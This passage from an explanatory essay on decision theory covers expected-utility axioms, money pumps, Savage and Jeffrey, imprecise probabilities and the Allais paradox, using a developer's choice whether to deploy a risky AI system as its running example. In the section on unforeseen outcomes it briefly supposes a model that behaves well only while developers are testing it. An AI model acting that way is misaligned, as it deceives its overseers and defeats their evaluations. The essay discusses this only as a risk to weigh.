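The weak point is the claim that the derived function is the person's true utility function. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare this to saying that a cash machine must be a tireless human bank teller because we can represent it as one. They also imagine Jones, who would maximise his expected utility by drinking the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. As long as all his choices fit those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, Jones satisfies the axioms, even though he hasn't maximised his own expected utility.

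Meacham and Weisberg argue that if "utility" simply means whatever number the theorem assigns, the advice to maximise expected utility is empty, since anyone who satisfies the axioms already follows it by definition. The more modest claim that people ought to choose as if they were maximising expected utility only repeats the argument's starting assumption that their preferences should satisfy the axioms.

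Zynda (2022), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, first printed in 2000, makes a related objection about probabilities. Preferences that fit the axioms also fit a description in which the person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, unless we assume the expected-utility framework. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that turns each probability p below 1 into 1/(1 − p) − 2, so a 50% belief becomes 0 and a 90% belief becomes 8. The order is unchanged, so a person described this way would still bet on the same events. Arrow's example did the same with utilities, squaring them and putting a square root in the rule to compensate. Philosophers still disagree about whether such descriptions attribute different states of mind to a person or the same state in different units, a question that *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* tries to settle.

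The example of Jones and his whisky is not much of a problem for an evaluator who wants to know which future is better, because that evaluator makes no claims about anybody's mind. The complaint that the theorem adds nothing to the axioms is more serious. The evaluator can't justify the developer's going ahead by pointing out that 0.8375 is more than 0.8, because the verdict came from the two judgements about gambles and from the axioms, as the calculation without utilities showed. To defend the verdict, the evaluator has to explain why S is no better than an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of extinction. That depends on what life in S and F is like and on what extinction would destroy.

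The axioms allow the evaluator to reject the verdict if they revise one of the judgements behind it. Buchak distinguishes two readings of "maximise expected utility". One is that you should maximise the expectation of the utility function you already have. The other is that there should be some utility function whose expectation you maximise, and only this reading is equivalent to the axioms. Someone who makes both judgements about the four futures and still thinks forgoing is better violates the axioms. They can fix this either by going ahead or by deciding that 80% was too low.

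### Judging gambles on extinction

A defender of the method can reply that it is meant to extend simple judgements to complicated cases. Two judgements about the four futures are enough to rank every prospect made up of them. Suppose a delay would change the probabilities to 0.90 for F, 0.06 for X and 0.04 for L. It scores 0.90 + 0.04 × (−0.25) = 0.89, which is higher than either of the other options if the delay itself causes no loss of utility.

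This is a good reply when the simple judgements are more reliable than the complicated ones. A traveller may know Bangkok well and still be unable to judge a lottery over twenty cities. But comparing S with an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of extinction is hardly simpler than the developer's original question of whether S is better than an 85% chance of F, a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of lock-in. An evaluator who can't answer that question probably doesn't know that the matching chance is 80% rather than 84%. The theorem is more useful when there are many outcomes or many options to rank.

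People's judgements about deadly gambles are also inconsistent. According to the Stanford entry, many people think they would never accept a gamble between gaining $10 and losing their life, however small the chance of death. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, despite the tiny risk of being killed by a car. We can check what people say about everyday risks against what they do, but nobody has a record of choices about human extinction, and an evaluator who misjudges it will never get feedback.

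Mistakes in judgements about very bad outcomes can also grow when we convert those judgements into utilities. The table keeps S at 0.8 and changes only the judgement about L.

| Chance of F, with L otherwise, that is as good as X | u(L) | Score for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.25 | 0.8375 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.80 |
| 90% | −9 | 0.40 |
| 99% | −99 | −4.10 |

At 50%, going ahead and forgoing are equally good. If the chance of flourishing that makes the gamble as good as extinction rises from 90% to 99%, the utility of L becomes eleven times as negative. Few people could say with any confidence whether extinction is as good as a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, or whether the chance of flourishing would have to be 99%.

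One safeguard is to ask more questions than the method needs. The evaluator's two answers imply that S is as good as an 84% chance of F with L otherwise. Suppose we ask the evaluator for this probability directly and the answer is 95%. That is higher than the 87% for going ahead, so it favours forgoing the system. The evaluator then has to revise at least one answer, but the axioms don't determine which one is wrong.

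A rough judgement can be enough to compare S with going ahead, even if the evaluator can't find an exact match for S. Suppose they are sure that S is better than a gamble with an 85% chance of F and a 15% chance of extinction. Going ahead has the same 85% chance of F, but part of the remaining 15% goes to L, which is worse than extinction. By independence, going ahead is worse than the gamble, so by transitivity it is also worse than S, however bad L is. The evaluator can reach this conclusion without any of the numbers in the table.

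### Money pumps

If the utilities depend entirely on the axioms and the judgements, an evaluator needs a reason to accept the axioms. The best-known arguments for them are money pumps like the earlier one for transitivity, in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* adds the requirement that this person know in advance what offers are coming, because losing money to someone with better information isn't necessarily irrational.

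In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, an academic with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. But he would give up $500 for the prestige of being an associate professor, and another $500 for the prestige of being a full professor. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes he has the original offer and $60 less.

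An academic who could see all three offers coming would avoid this loss. He would know that after the second swap he would pay to get the full professorship back, so he would stop at the assistant professorship. Gustafsson constructs an "upfront" money pump that works on someone with foresight. In a version with the dean, the academic can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship for good. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship, and if he refuses that too, the assistant professorship. He reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take the assistant job. To avoid ending up there, he would accept the associate job at the second offer. He would rather pay $20 for the full professorship than end up with the associate job, so he pays, even though he could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

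He might object that he isn't paying for the same thing, because a full professorship he could have had for free differs from one he had to buy. Gustafsson replies that with no limit on such distinctions, any sequence of choices would count as rational. Gustafsson's rule is that two outcomes are different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. By the same rule, an evaluator of the four futures can list flourishing with consent and flourishing without it separately if the difference matters, but not merely to make inconsistent judgements consistent.

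A similar scheme works against violations of independence. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers an even gamble between B and C to an even gamble between A and C. They start with the gamble between A and C, and pay a small fee to exchange it for the one between B and C. If the gamble yields B, they pay again to exchange B for A. If it yields C, they have still lost the first fee. Either way, they would have done better to keep the first gamble. Someone who foresees the second exchange can avoid this simple version too, but Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence.

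For continuity, he finds only something close to a sure loss. Someone who prefers S to every gamble that includes any chance of X will pay the same fixed price to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as to remove a chance a trillion times smaller. This looks extravagant, but it isn't a sure loss, because the person gets a lower chance of extinction for the money.

Buchak explains that philosophers usually treat the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency. The person values a series of trades one way when considering them singly and another way when considering them as a package. On this view, a government with cyclic preferences among AI policies is inconsistent even if no trader ever charges it a fee for each switch.

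Some writers on AI instead use the same theorem to predict that capable AI systems will themselves maximise expected utility, because others could exploit them if they did not. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no theorem shows this. Even if the prediction were true, we could infer little from it without knowing a system's goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

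Money pumps are arguments about preferences, so they don't directly support the axioms for betterness. Broome (1991), in *The Coherence of Good*, argues that betterness also satisfies the axioms. The most direct argument would show that rational preferences satisfy them and then identify betterness with some rational person's preferences, but Broome concludes that this can't completely succeed. An evaluator therefore has to defend the axioms for betterness one by one. Transitivity may follow from the meaning of "better", but that doesn't establish that extinction and lock-in are comparable, or that some chance of flourishing is high enough to balance them.

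## Finding probabilities for events without precedent

The standard gamble uses probabilities that the evaluator already has, such as an 80% chance of F, but people making real decisions rarely have them. The Stanford entry *Decision Theory* gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. Even with good weather statistics for the region, she has to judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. An evaluator of advanced AI has no such statistics.

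Two theories derive probabilities and utilities together from an ordering of options. Savage published his in 1954, and Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed theirs in the 1960s.

### Savage's theory

In Savage's theory, a state specifies every fact that the evaluator is unsure about and can't control. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather. Acts contain no probabilities. To find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely, we ask which one they would rather have a prize depend on.

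We can turn these comparisons into numbers with an urn of 100 balls. Suppose someone can bet on rain tomorrow or on drawing a red ball from the urn, and either bet would win them the same holiday. If they prefer to bet on rain when up to 60 balls are red, but on the urn when 61 are, their probability of rain is between 0.60 and 0.61.

For this test to work, the ordering of acts must meet several conditions besides completeness and transitivity. The ranking of two outcomes can't depend on the state in which they occur, and the choice of prize can't affect which event someone prefers to bet on. There must also be events so improbable that attaching a terrible outcome to one of them never reverses a strict preference. This last condition serves as a continuity axiom.

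The best-known condition is the sure-thing principle, a version of the independence axiom for states. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, which act is better doesn't depend on what that outcome is.

Savage proved from these conditions that the ordering of acts matches their expected utilities for exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to an affine transform. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) proves a more general version that also covers some cases with finitely many states.

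Savage's full set of axioms also implies that utility is bounded. If utility had no upper limit, we could find outcomes with utilities above 2, 4, 8 and so on, and assign them to events with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome would add more than 1 to the act's expected utility, so the total would be infinite. An axiom for acts with infinitely many outcomes implies that all acts with infinite expected utility are equally good, but the sure-thing principle implies that improving one of the act's outcomes makes it better. The axioms therefore rule out unbounded utility, though this doesn't settle whether utility ought to be bounded.

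The sure-thing principle depends on Savage's requirement that the states be independent of the choice. Otherwise, as Bradley's *Decision Theory* points out, two acts could have the same possible outcomes while one made the good outcome more likely. Savage's theorem is supposed to reveal a person's beliefs, but we need to know some of those beliefs already to check whether the principle applies.

One solution is to define each state by what would happen under each option. A state might be "if the developer goes ahead now, humanity goes extinct; if the developer waits a year, it flourishes". The developer's choice doesn't affect whether this is true. With three possible outcomes for each of the two options, there are nine such states, and the evaluator has to judge how likely each one is.

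### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage also assumed that every way of assigning outcomes to states is an act, and that the evaluator can rank all these acts. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. Here are four acts in a case with two states, one in which the AI system would be harmless and one in which it would kill everyone.

| Act | If the system is harmless | If the system is lethal |
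|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Flourishing with AI | Extinction by AI |
| Forgo the system | The world without the system | The world without the system |
| Swap the results | Extinction by AI | Flourishing with AI |
| Extinction regardless | Extinction by AI | Extinction by AI |

Of the four acts, the developer can choose only two, going ahead with the system or forgoing it. The other two are contradictory because they require a harmless system to kill everyone. Savage's proof still depends on acts like these. For example, the theory ranks outcomes by comparing acts that have the same outcome in every state.

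Calling the outcome just "extinction" would remove the contradiction, since an asteroid could kill everyone in a world where AI is harmless. But Savage's theory also requires each outcome to be equally good in every state, so its description has to include everything that affects its value. If it is worse for humanity to die by its own invention than by an asteroid, the description has to include "by AI" again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that some philosophers consider these nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result.

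Bradley gives a similar example about life insurance. The value of a payout depends on whether the policyholder is alive, so the outcome has to be "payout and dead", which can't occur in a state where the policyholder is alive. The economist Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection with Savage in 1971. Savage replied that the impossible acts are "something like construction lines in geometry", and that an outcome is ultimately an experience, which should have the same value in any state. Bradley answers that even experiences vary in value with the state, since nobody wants to be amused when a close friend has just died. Savage's reply helps even less with extinction, which nobody would be there to experience.

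The test with prizes also fails for extinction. A prize such as a holiday is worthless to people who have died, so they would rather bet on AI being harmless, however likely they think extinction is.

*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) suggests a way to use fewer impossible acts, showing that two outcomes of unequal value that are available in every state are enough if the theory covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. For AI, these could be the world without the system and a slightly richer version of that world. The evaluator can then ask whether it would be better to get the richer version if the unbuilt system would have been lethal or if a red ball is drawn from the urn. Nobody builds the system in either case, so people are alive to receive the prize.

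### The Bolker-Jeffrey theory

Jeffrey's solution was to drop the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory they are all propositions, such as "the developer goes ahead" or "humanity goes extinct". The evaluator ranks propositions by how good it would be if they were true. Jeffrey called the resulting utilities desirabilities. If A and B can't both be true, then

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

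For example, suppose the developer has gone ahead and we hear only that things ended in disaster, meaning X or L. With the earlier probabilities and utilities, the desirability of this news is

[0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × (−0.25)] / 0.15 = −0.083.

The average desirability of extinction and lock-in, weighted by their probabilities, is −0.083. This is closer to the 0 for extinction than to the −0.25 for lock-in because extinction is twice as likely. The desirability of going ahead is then 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−0.083), or 0.8375, as before.

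Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains why the Bolker-Jeffrey theory avoids impossible acts. Other theories form gambles by attaching arbitrary probabilities to outcomes, which can mean imagining that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather. The standard gamble also required imagining something impossible, since no lottery could offer an 80% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of extinction. In the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, "X or L" means that one of them happens, and each keeps its real-world probability. The ordering leaves out propositions that the evaluator considers impossible, such as a harmless AI killing everyone, so nobody has to rank them.

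The Bolker-Jeffrey theory doesn't need final outcomes either. Savage used "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome, but Broome points out that its value depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning. Similarly, the value of F depends partly on how likely the flourishing is to last. Under the theory, the evaluator can always divide F further, for example into flourishing for a century and flourishing for a million years.

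Two conditions distinguish the theory from Savage's: averaging and impartiality. Under the averaging condition, "A or B" ranks between A and B, or level with them if they are equally good. This provides a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is better than both. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally likely, because if A were less likely than B, C would have more weight in "A or C" than in "B or C". Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whichever C we use. Jeffrey admitted that he had no independent argument for impartiality: "The axiom is there because we need it."

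### One ordering, two sets of probabilities

The drawback of avoiding impossible gambles is that the ordering no longer determines a single set of probabilities. The table gives two descriptions of the same ordering, for worlds in which the developer goes ahead. It sets the average desirability of going ahead to 0.

| Outcome | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
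|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.850 | 0.163 | 0.919 | 0.150 |
| X | 0.100 | −0.838 | 0.058 | −1.441 |
| L | 0.050 | −1.088 | 0.023 | −2.384 |

We get the second description by multiplying each probability by 1 + 0.5u, where u is the outcome's desirability in the first description, and dividing u by the same factor. The new probabilities still add up to one. Both descriptions rank F, X, L and all their combinations in the same order, so we can't tell from that ordering whether the evaluator thinks extinction has a 10% chance, or thinks it has a 5.8% chance and is considerably worse.

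This rescaling works only if 1 + 0.5u is positive, so an outcome with a desirability below −2 would get a negative probability. If desirability has no lower limit, replacing 0.5 with a smaller positive number doesn't help, because some outcome will still be bad enough to cause the same problem. A negative number fails in the same way if desirability has no upper limit. The probabilities are therefore unique only if desirability is unbounded in both directions, because then no such rescaling is possible.

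In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences don't completely determine their beliefs. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone dislike this, but the philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right, because we shouldn't expect preferences to do so, according to the Stanford entry *Decision Theory*. To narrow down the beliefs, Joyce adds conditions on the person's judgments about which propositions are more likely. This suits an evaluator of AI, who should in any case base the probability of extinction on evidence about AI systems and the people who run them.

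Broome thinks the theory works better for valuing prospects than for making decisions. He uses a case in which two self-interested twins each choose whether to be nice or nasty. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If they choose differently, the nasty twin gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. If there is a 90% chance that they choose alike, the desirability of being nice is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while that of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Being nice scores higher because it is evidence that the other twin will be nice. But it doesn't cause the other twin to be nice, and whatever the other twin does, being nasty gets more.

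Broome accepts that each twin should act nasty, but thinks it would be better for each twin if she acted nice. Two similar AI companies deciding whether to pause could be in the same position. News that one will pause is good partly because it is evidence that the other will too, even if pausing would cost the first company money and have no effect on what its rival does. An evaluator can count the rival's likely pause when judging which prospect is better, but a company deciding what it should do must count only the effects of its own choice.

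### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Both theories assume that the evaluator can list the possibilities. An advanced AI system might lead to an outcome that nobody has yet described, and the table of four futures would not include that outcome.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they named reverse Bayesianism, for updating probabilities after the discovery of a new possibility. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose an evaluator realises that humans might live comfortably under AI systems that make every important decision, and gives this a 10% chance. The probability of F then falls from 0.85 to 0.765, X from 0.10 to 0.09, and L from 0.05 to 0.045.

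The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be a reason to change the ratios. In one of their examples, your partner says they have to work late, but you see them entering your best friend's house and become convinced that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. Similarly, an evaluator may never have considered that a model could behave well only while developers are testing it. After thinking of this, the evaluator should probably raise the probability of extinction relative to flourishing, because good test results were a reason to expect flourishing.

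An evaluator can also allow for surprises in advance by adding a catch-all outcome, "none of the above". In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. Such a person assigns a probability to making a discovery and a utility to what they might find, and both affect their choices. If the utility represents preferences, it can simply reflect how much the person fears the unknown, but if it represents betterness, the evaluator needs a reason to think unknown outcomes would be good or bad.

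In the running example, suppose going ahead has a 10% chance of the catch-all, and the other three outcomes shrink in proportion. If v is the utility of the catch-all, going ahead scores

0.9 × 0.8375 + 0.1 × v = 0.754 + 0.1v.

This is more than the 0.8 for S only if v is above about 0.46, roughly halfway between extinction and flourishing. The evaluator has to decide whether an outcome they can't describe would be that good. But surprises could also happen without the system. If that option had the same 10% chance of the same catch-all, it would add equally to both sides and the developer should still go ahead. So the evaluator has to estimate how much more likely, or how much worse, the surprises would be with the system than without it. Past technologies offer some evidence, though none of them could act on its own to the extent that an advanced AI system might.

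### Estimates of the risk from AI

Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

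Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The closer agreement among these answers is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what humans have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if rapidly. Some people who work on AI give much higher figures for extinction, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said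 more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

These figures can't go directly into the table of four futures. The researchers' question combined extinction with disempowerment, which could include some versions of L. A catastrophe by the panel's definition could leave up to 90% of people alive. None of the estimates covers one developer's decision to go ahead with one system, which might change the overall risk only slightly. The panel's figures come closest to what the evaluator needs because they compare two paths for AI, but they concern the pace of progress everywhere rather than one developer's choice.

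Still, the spread shows how far apart reasonable inputs could be. Keep the chance of L at 0.05 and let x be the chance of extinction if the developer goes ahead. The chance of F is then 0.95 − x, and going ahead scores

(0.95 − x) × 1 + x × 0 + 0.05 × (−0.25) = 0.9375 − x.

| Chance of extinction | Score for going ahead | Score for forgoing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9175 | 0.80 | Go ahead |
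| 0.05 | 0.8875 | 0.80 | Go ahead |
| 0.10 | 0.8375 | 0.80 | Go ahead |
| 0.1375 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Equally good |
| 0.20 | 0.7375 | 0.80 | Forgo |

Going ahead is the better choice only if x is below 13.75%. If an evaluator used the researchers' answers for x, they would choose to go ahead based on the median of 5% but to forgo based on the mean of 16.2%.

### Using a range of probabilities

Some philosophers and economists conclude that an evaluator with poor evidence shouldn't pick a single probability. Bradley compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of many trials with a coin we know nothing about. We might give both a 50% chance of landing heads, but we have much better grounds for doing so with the tested coin. An imprecise probability represents poor evidence with a range of values, or more generally with a set of probability functions.

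Bradley points out that weighting each probability in the range by its reliability produces a single probability again, the weighted average. If 0.02 and 0.20 have equal weight, the average is 0.11, and the developer should go ahead. If 0.20 has twice the weight of 0.02, the average is 0.14, and the developer should forgo the system. Imprecise probabilities are for evaluators who can't justify any particular weights.

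A range can also result from leaving some probability unassigned. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies this in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally general AI agent. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain point, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than one. Other researchers have interpreted the shortfall as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and consider it just as natural to interpret the shortfall as ignorance, where the missing probability could belong to any continuation.

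Suppose an evaluator assigns 0.80 to F, 0.10 to X and 0.05 to L, but doesn't know how to assign the remaining 0.05. Going ahead scores 0.8375 if all of it goes to F and 0.775 if all of it goes to L. S scores 0.8, which falls within this range, so uncertainty about just 0.05 of the probability leaves the verdict open.

An evaluator with a range of probabilities needs a rule for choosing between options. The most cautious common rule, maximin expected utility, compares options by their lowest expected utility across the range. If the chance of extinction is anywhere from 0.02 to 0.20, the lowest expected utility of going ahead is 0.7375, and the developer should forgo the system. The verdict depends entirely on the top of the range. If the range ended at 0.13, the developer should go ahead. An evaluator may find it even harder to justify an upper limit than a best guess.

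A compromise rule associated with Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest scores. Here it favours going ahead unless the lowest score gets more than about 65% of the weight. The evaluator then has to defend choosing a weight above or below that threshold, which is no easier than defending a probability.

Other rules are more permissive. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in the range. Maximality excludes an option only if some other option is better for every probability in the range. Both rules permit the developer either to go ahead with the system or to forgo it.

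Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose the developer could also toss a coin to decide, but would lose 0.01 in utility by doing so. Tossing the coin has an expected utility of about 0.85 if the chance of extinction is 0.02, and 0.76 if it is 0.20. Maximality permits the coin toss because it beats forgoing at 0.02 and going ahead at 0.20. But it is never the best of the three options, so E-admissibility excludes it.

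The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that no rule for making decisions with ranges of probabilities is satisfactory. He imagines someone who knows they are about to be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

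A person with a single probability for the claim will never refuse both bets, because A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But under the permissive rules, a person whose probabilities range from 10% to 80% may refuse A, because it loses money on average if the probability is 80%, and then refuse B, because it loses money on average if the probability is 10%. They would then miss out on the $5 they could have had.

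Someone who uses the cautious rule will refuse both bets if they judge each one separately, but they can avoid this by planning ahead. They can see that after accepting A they would accept B, which would guarantee the $5, and that after refusing A they would refuse B, so they accept A. A defender of the permissive rules can likewise say that people should choose a plan for the whole series of offers. People would then have to stick to the plan when the second offer comes, even though their rule would permit refusing it if it were the only offer.

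A government could make this mistake with AI over several years. It might refuse to fund a safety programme that helps only if AI is dangerous, and later refuse an investment that pays off only if AI is safe, even though doing both would have been better than doing neither. It could avoid this by considering the two decisions together, but governments often don't know what they will have to decide next.

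Elga's argument is a reason to want a single probability, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. The evaluator may not need one for the developer's choice, since it is enough to know whether the chance of extinction is above or below 0.1375. Evidence that narrowed the range to between 0.02 and 0.12 would settle the choice under every rule described here. But the threshold depends on the utilities. If S had a utility of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the threshold would be 0.0375, which is within that range, so the same evidence would not settle the choice.

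## Deciding whether risk itself should count

The threshold of 13.75% also depends on how the evaluator combines the numbers. A cautious evaluator could accept every probability and utility in the example and still object to averaging the utilities, weighted by probability. S is familiar, while going ahead could lead to anything from flourishing to permanent tyranny, and that spread may seem to be a reason against going ahead.

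Expected utility theory allows some caution, since an evaluator who rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis can use a concave utility function, such as the square root of good. But caution can only affect the utilities assigned to outcomes. The theory then ranks prospects by their average utility alone, so if S has a utility of 0.8, getting S for certain is exactly as good as any prospect that averages 0.8, however widely its outcomes vary.

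This follows from the independence axiom, which lets us value each part of a prospect without looking at the rest. In the running example, a 5% chance of L contributes 0.05 × (−0.25) = −0.0125, whether the other 95% is all S or all extinction. Someone who cares about spread cares about how the possible outcomes compare with each other, such as how far the worst falls below the rest, and a sum of separate contributions can't include that.

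### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published a thought experiment in 1953 to show that a reasonable person can violate independence. The table uses his amounts, in millions of francs, as given in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021). Someone chooses between A and B and then, as a separate problem, between C and D, before drawing one ball from an urn of 100.

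| Option | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A and D, as Allais thought they should. If they maximise expected utility, choosing A over B means that

u(100) > 0.89 × u(100) + 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0).

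Choosing D over C means that

0.10 × u(500) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100) + 0.89 × u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so valuing the first 100 million francs more than the next 400 million can't explain the conflict. As the table shows, A and B differ only on balls 1 to 11, and C and D differ on those balls in exactly the same way. Under independence, the prize on the other 89 balls shouldn't affect the choice, because it is the same for both options in each pair.

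Allais gave two reasons why risk itself should count. A guarantees a fortune, and it may be prudent to keep a guarantee rather than accept any chance of getting nothing. With C and D there is no guarantee to keep, and the chances of getting nothing are nearly equal, so the larger prize is more attractive. He also argued that an extra 1% chance of getting nothing matters more when there was no such chance before than when there was already an 89% chance. Baccelli and Mongin emphasise that Allais was arguing about what is reasonable, so it isn't enough to reply that people make mistakes with probabilities.

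### Describing the outcomes more fully

Broome's reply, as the Stanford entry *Decision Theory* explains, is that the table describes the outcomes badly. If it is rational to treat getting nothing under B differently from getting nothing under D, they are different outcomes. Someone who chooses B and draws ball 1 has turned down a certain fortune and then missed a 99% chance of one. They end up with no money and a bitter disappointment. Someone who gets nothing under D never expected much. If we write 0* for getting nothing with the disappointment, the condition for choosing A becomes

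0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0*),

which no longer contradicts the choice of D.

The disappointment may have to be severe, though. On a scale where getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting 500 million has a utility of 1, suppose 100 million has a utility of 0.9. Both choices then maximise expected utility as long as 0* is below −0.1. If its utility is 0.8 instead, 0* has to be below −1.2, which makes the disappointment worse than losing the entire 500 million.

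Disappointment can't make extinction worse, because nobody would be left to feel it. An evaluator could still say that extinction is worse if it results from an unnecessary gamble. With the other utilities unchanged, this reverses the verdict on going ahead only if extinction from such a gamble has a utility below −0.375, which is worse than lock-in at −0.25. An evaluator who considers lock-in worse than any kind of extinction therefore can't use this argument to justify forgoing the system.

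Redescribing outcomes can also make any preferences look consistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem to violate transitivity. Maurice explains that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If "staying home" is split into two outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle. But if people can split outcomes whenever they like, nobody ever violates transitivity or independence.

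Broome suggests two ways to prevent this. The first is to count outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, a rule Gustafsson also uses in his money-pump arguments. The second is to allow any distinction but add rational requirements of indifference, so that a rational person has to be indifferent between two outcomes if the difference between them gives no reason to prefer either. Maurice may then list the two ways of staying home separately, but if the charge of cowardice is silly, he has to value them equally, and his preferences are cyclic after all.

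Both solutions require a judgement about what is worth caring about, and Broome thinks this makes a popular view of rationality untenable. His 1993 paper *Can a Humean be moderate?* describes a moderate Humean as someone who holds that no single preference is irrational, though some combinations are. A requirement to be indifferent between two options would make a single preference irrational, so the moderate Humean can't accept it. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must accept that rationality permits any pattern of preferences between options people could actually face. This is less of a problem for an evaluator who ranks futures by betterness, since they need to judge which differences between futures matter anyway.

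The philosopher James Dreier considers Broome's requirements too strict. Mamou reports that, for Dreier, Maurice is rational if he really cares about what he turned down, and irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle. Mamou doubts that this test works, but also defends moderate Humeans. Decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything the person cares about, and it isn't meant to settle whether they should care. The axioms still constrain preferences once the description is settled. But an evaluator who wants to persuade other people also has to defend the description, because they may reject it.

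Baccelli and Mongin point out another problem: relabelling an outcome removes the contradiction without explaining the choices. When they tried to explain the choices using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they found that the resulting account could preserve the independence axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. They conclude that we eventually have to decide whether the axiom or the choices are rational.

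### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak defends the choices. In her theory, getting nothing is equally bad under B and D, but how much it lowers the value of an option depends on what else could have happened. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates this with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. According to expected utility theory, she should take the gamble, which averages 50. Pettigrew thinks it is quite rational for her to choose the 49.

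Buchak represents this attitude with a risk function r, which rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The risk-weighted expected utility of a prospect is

REU = Σ [r(P(≥x)) − r(P(>x))] × u(x),

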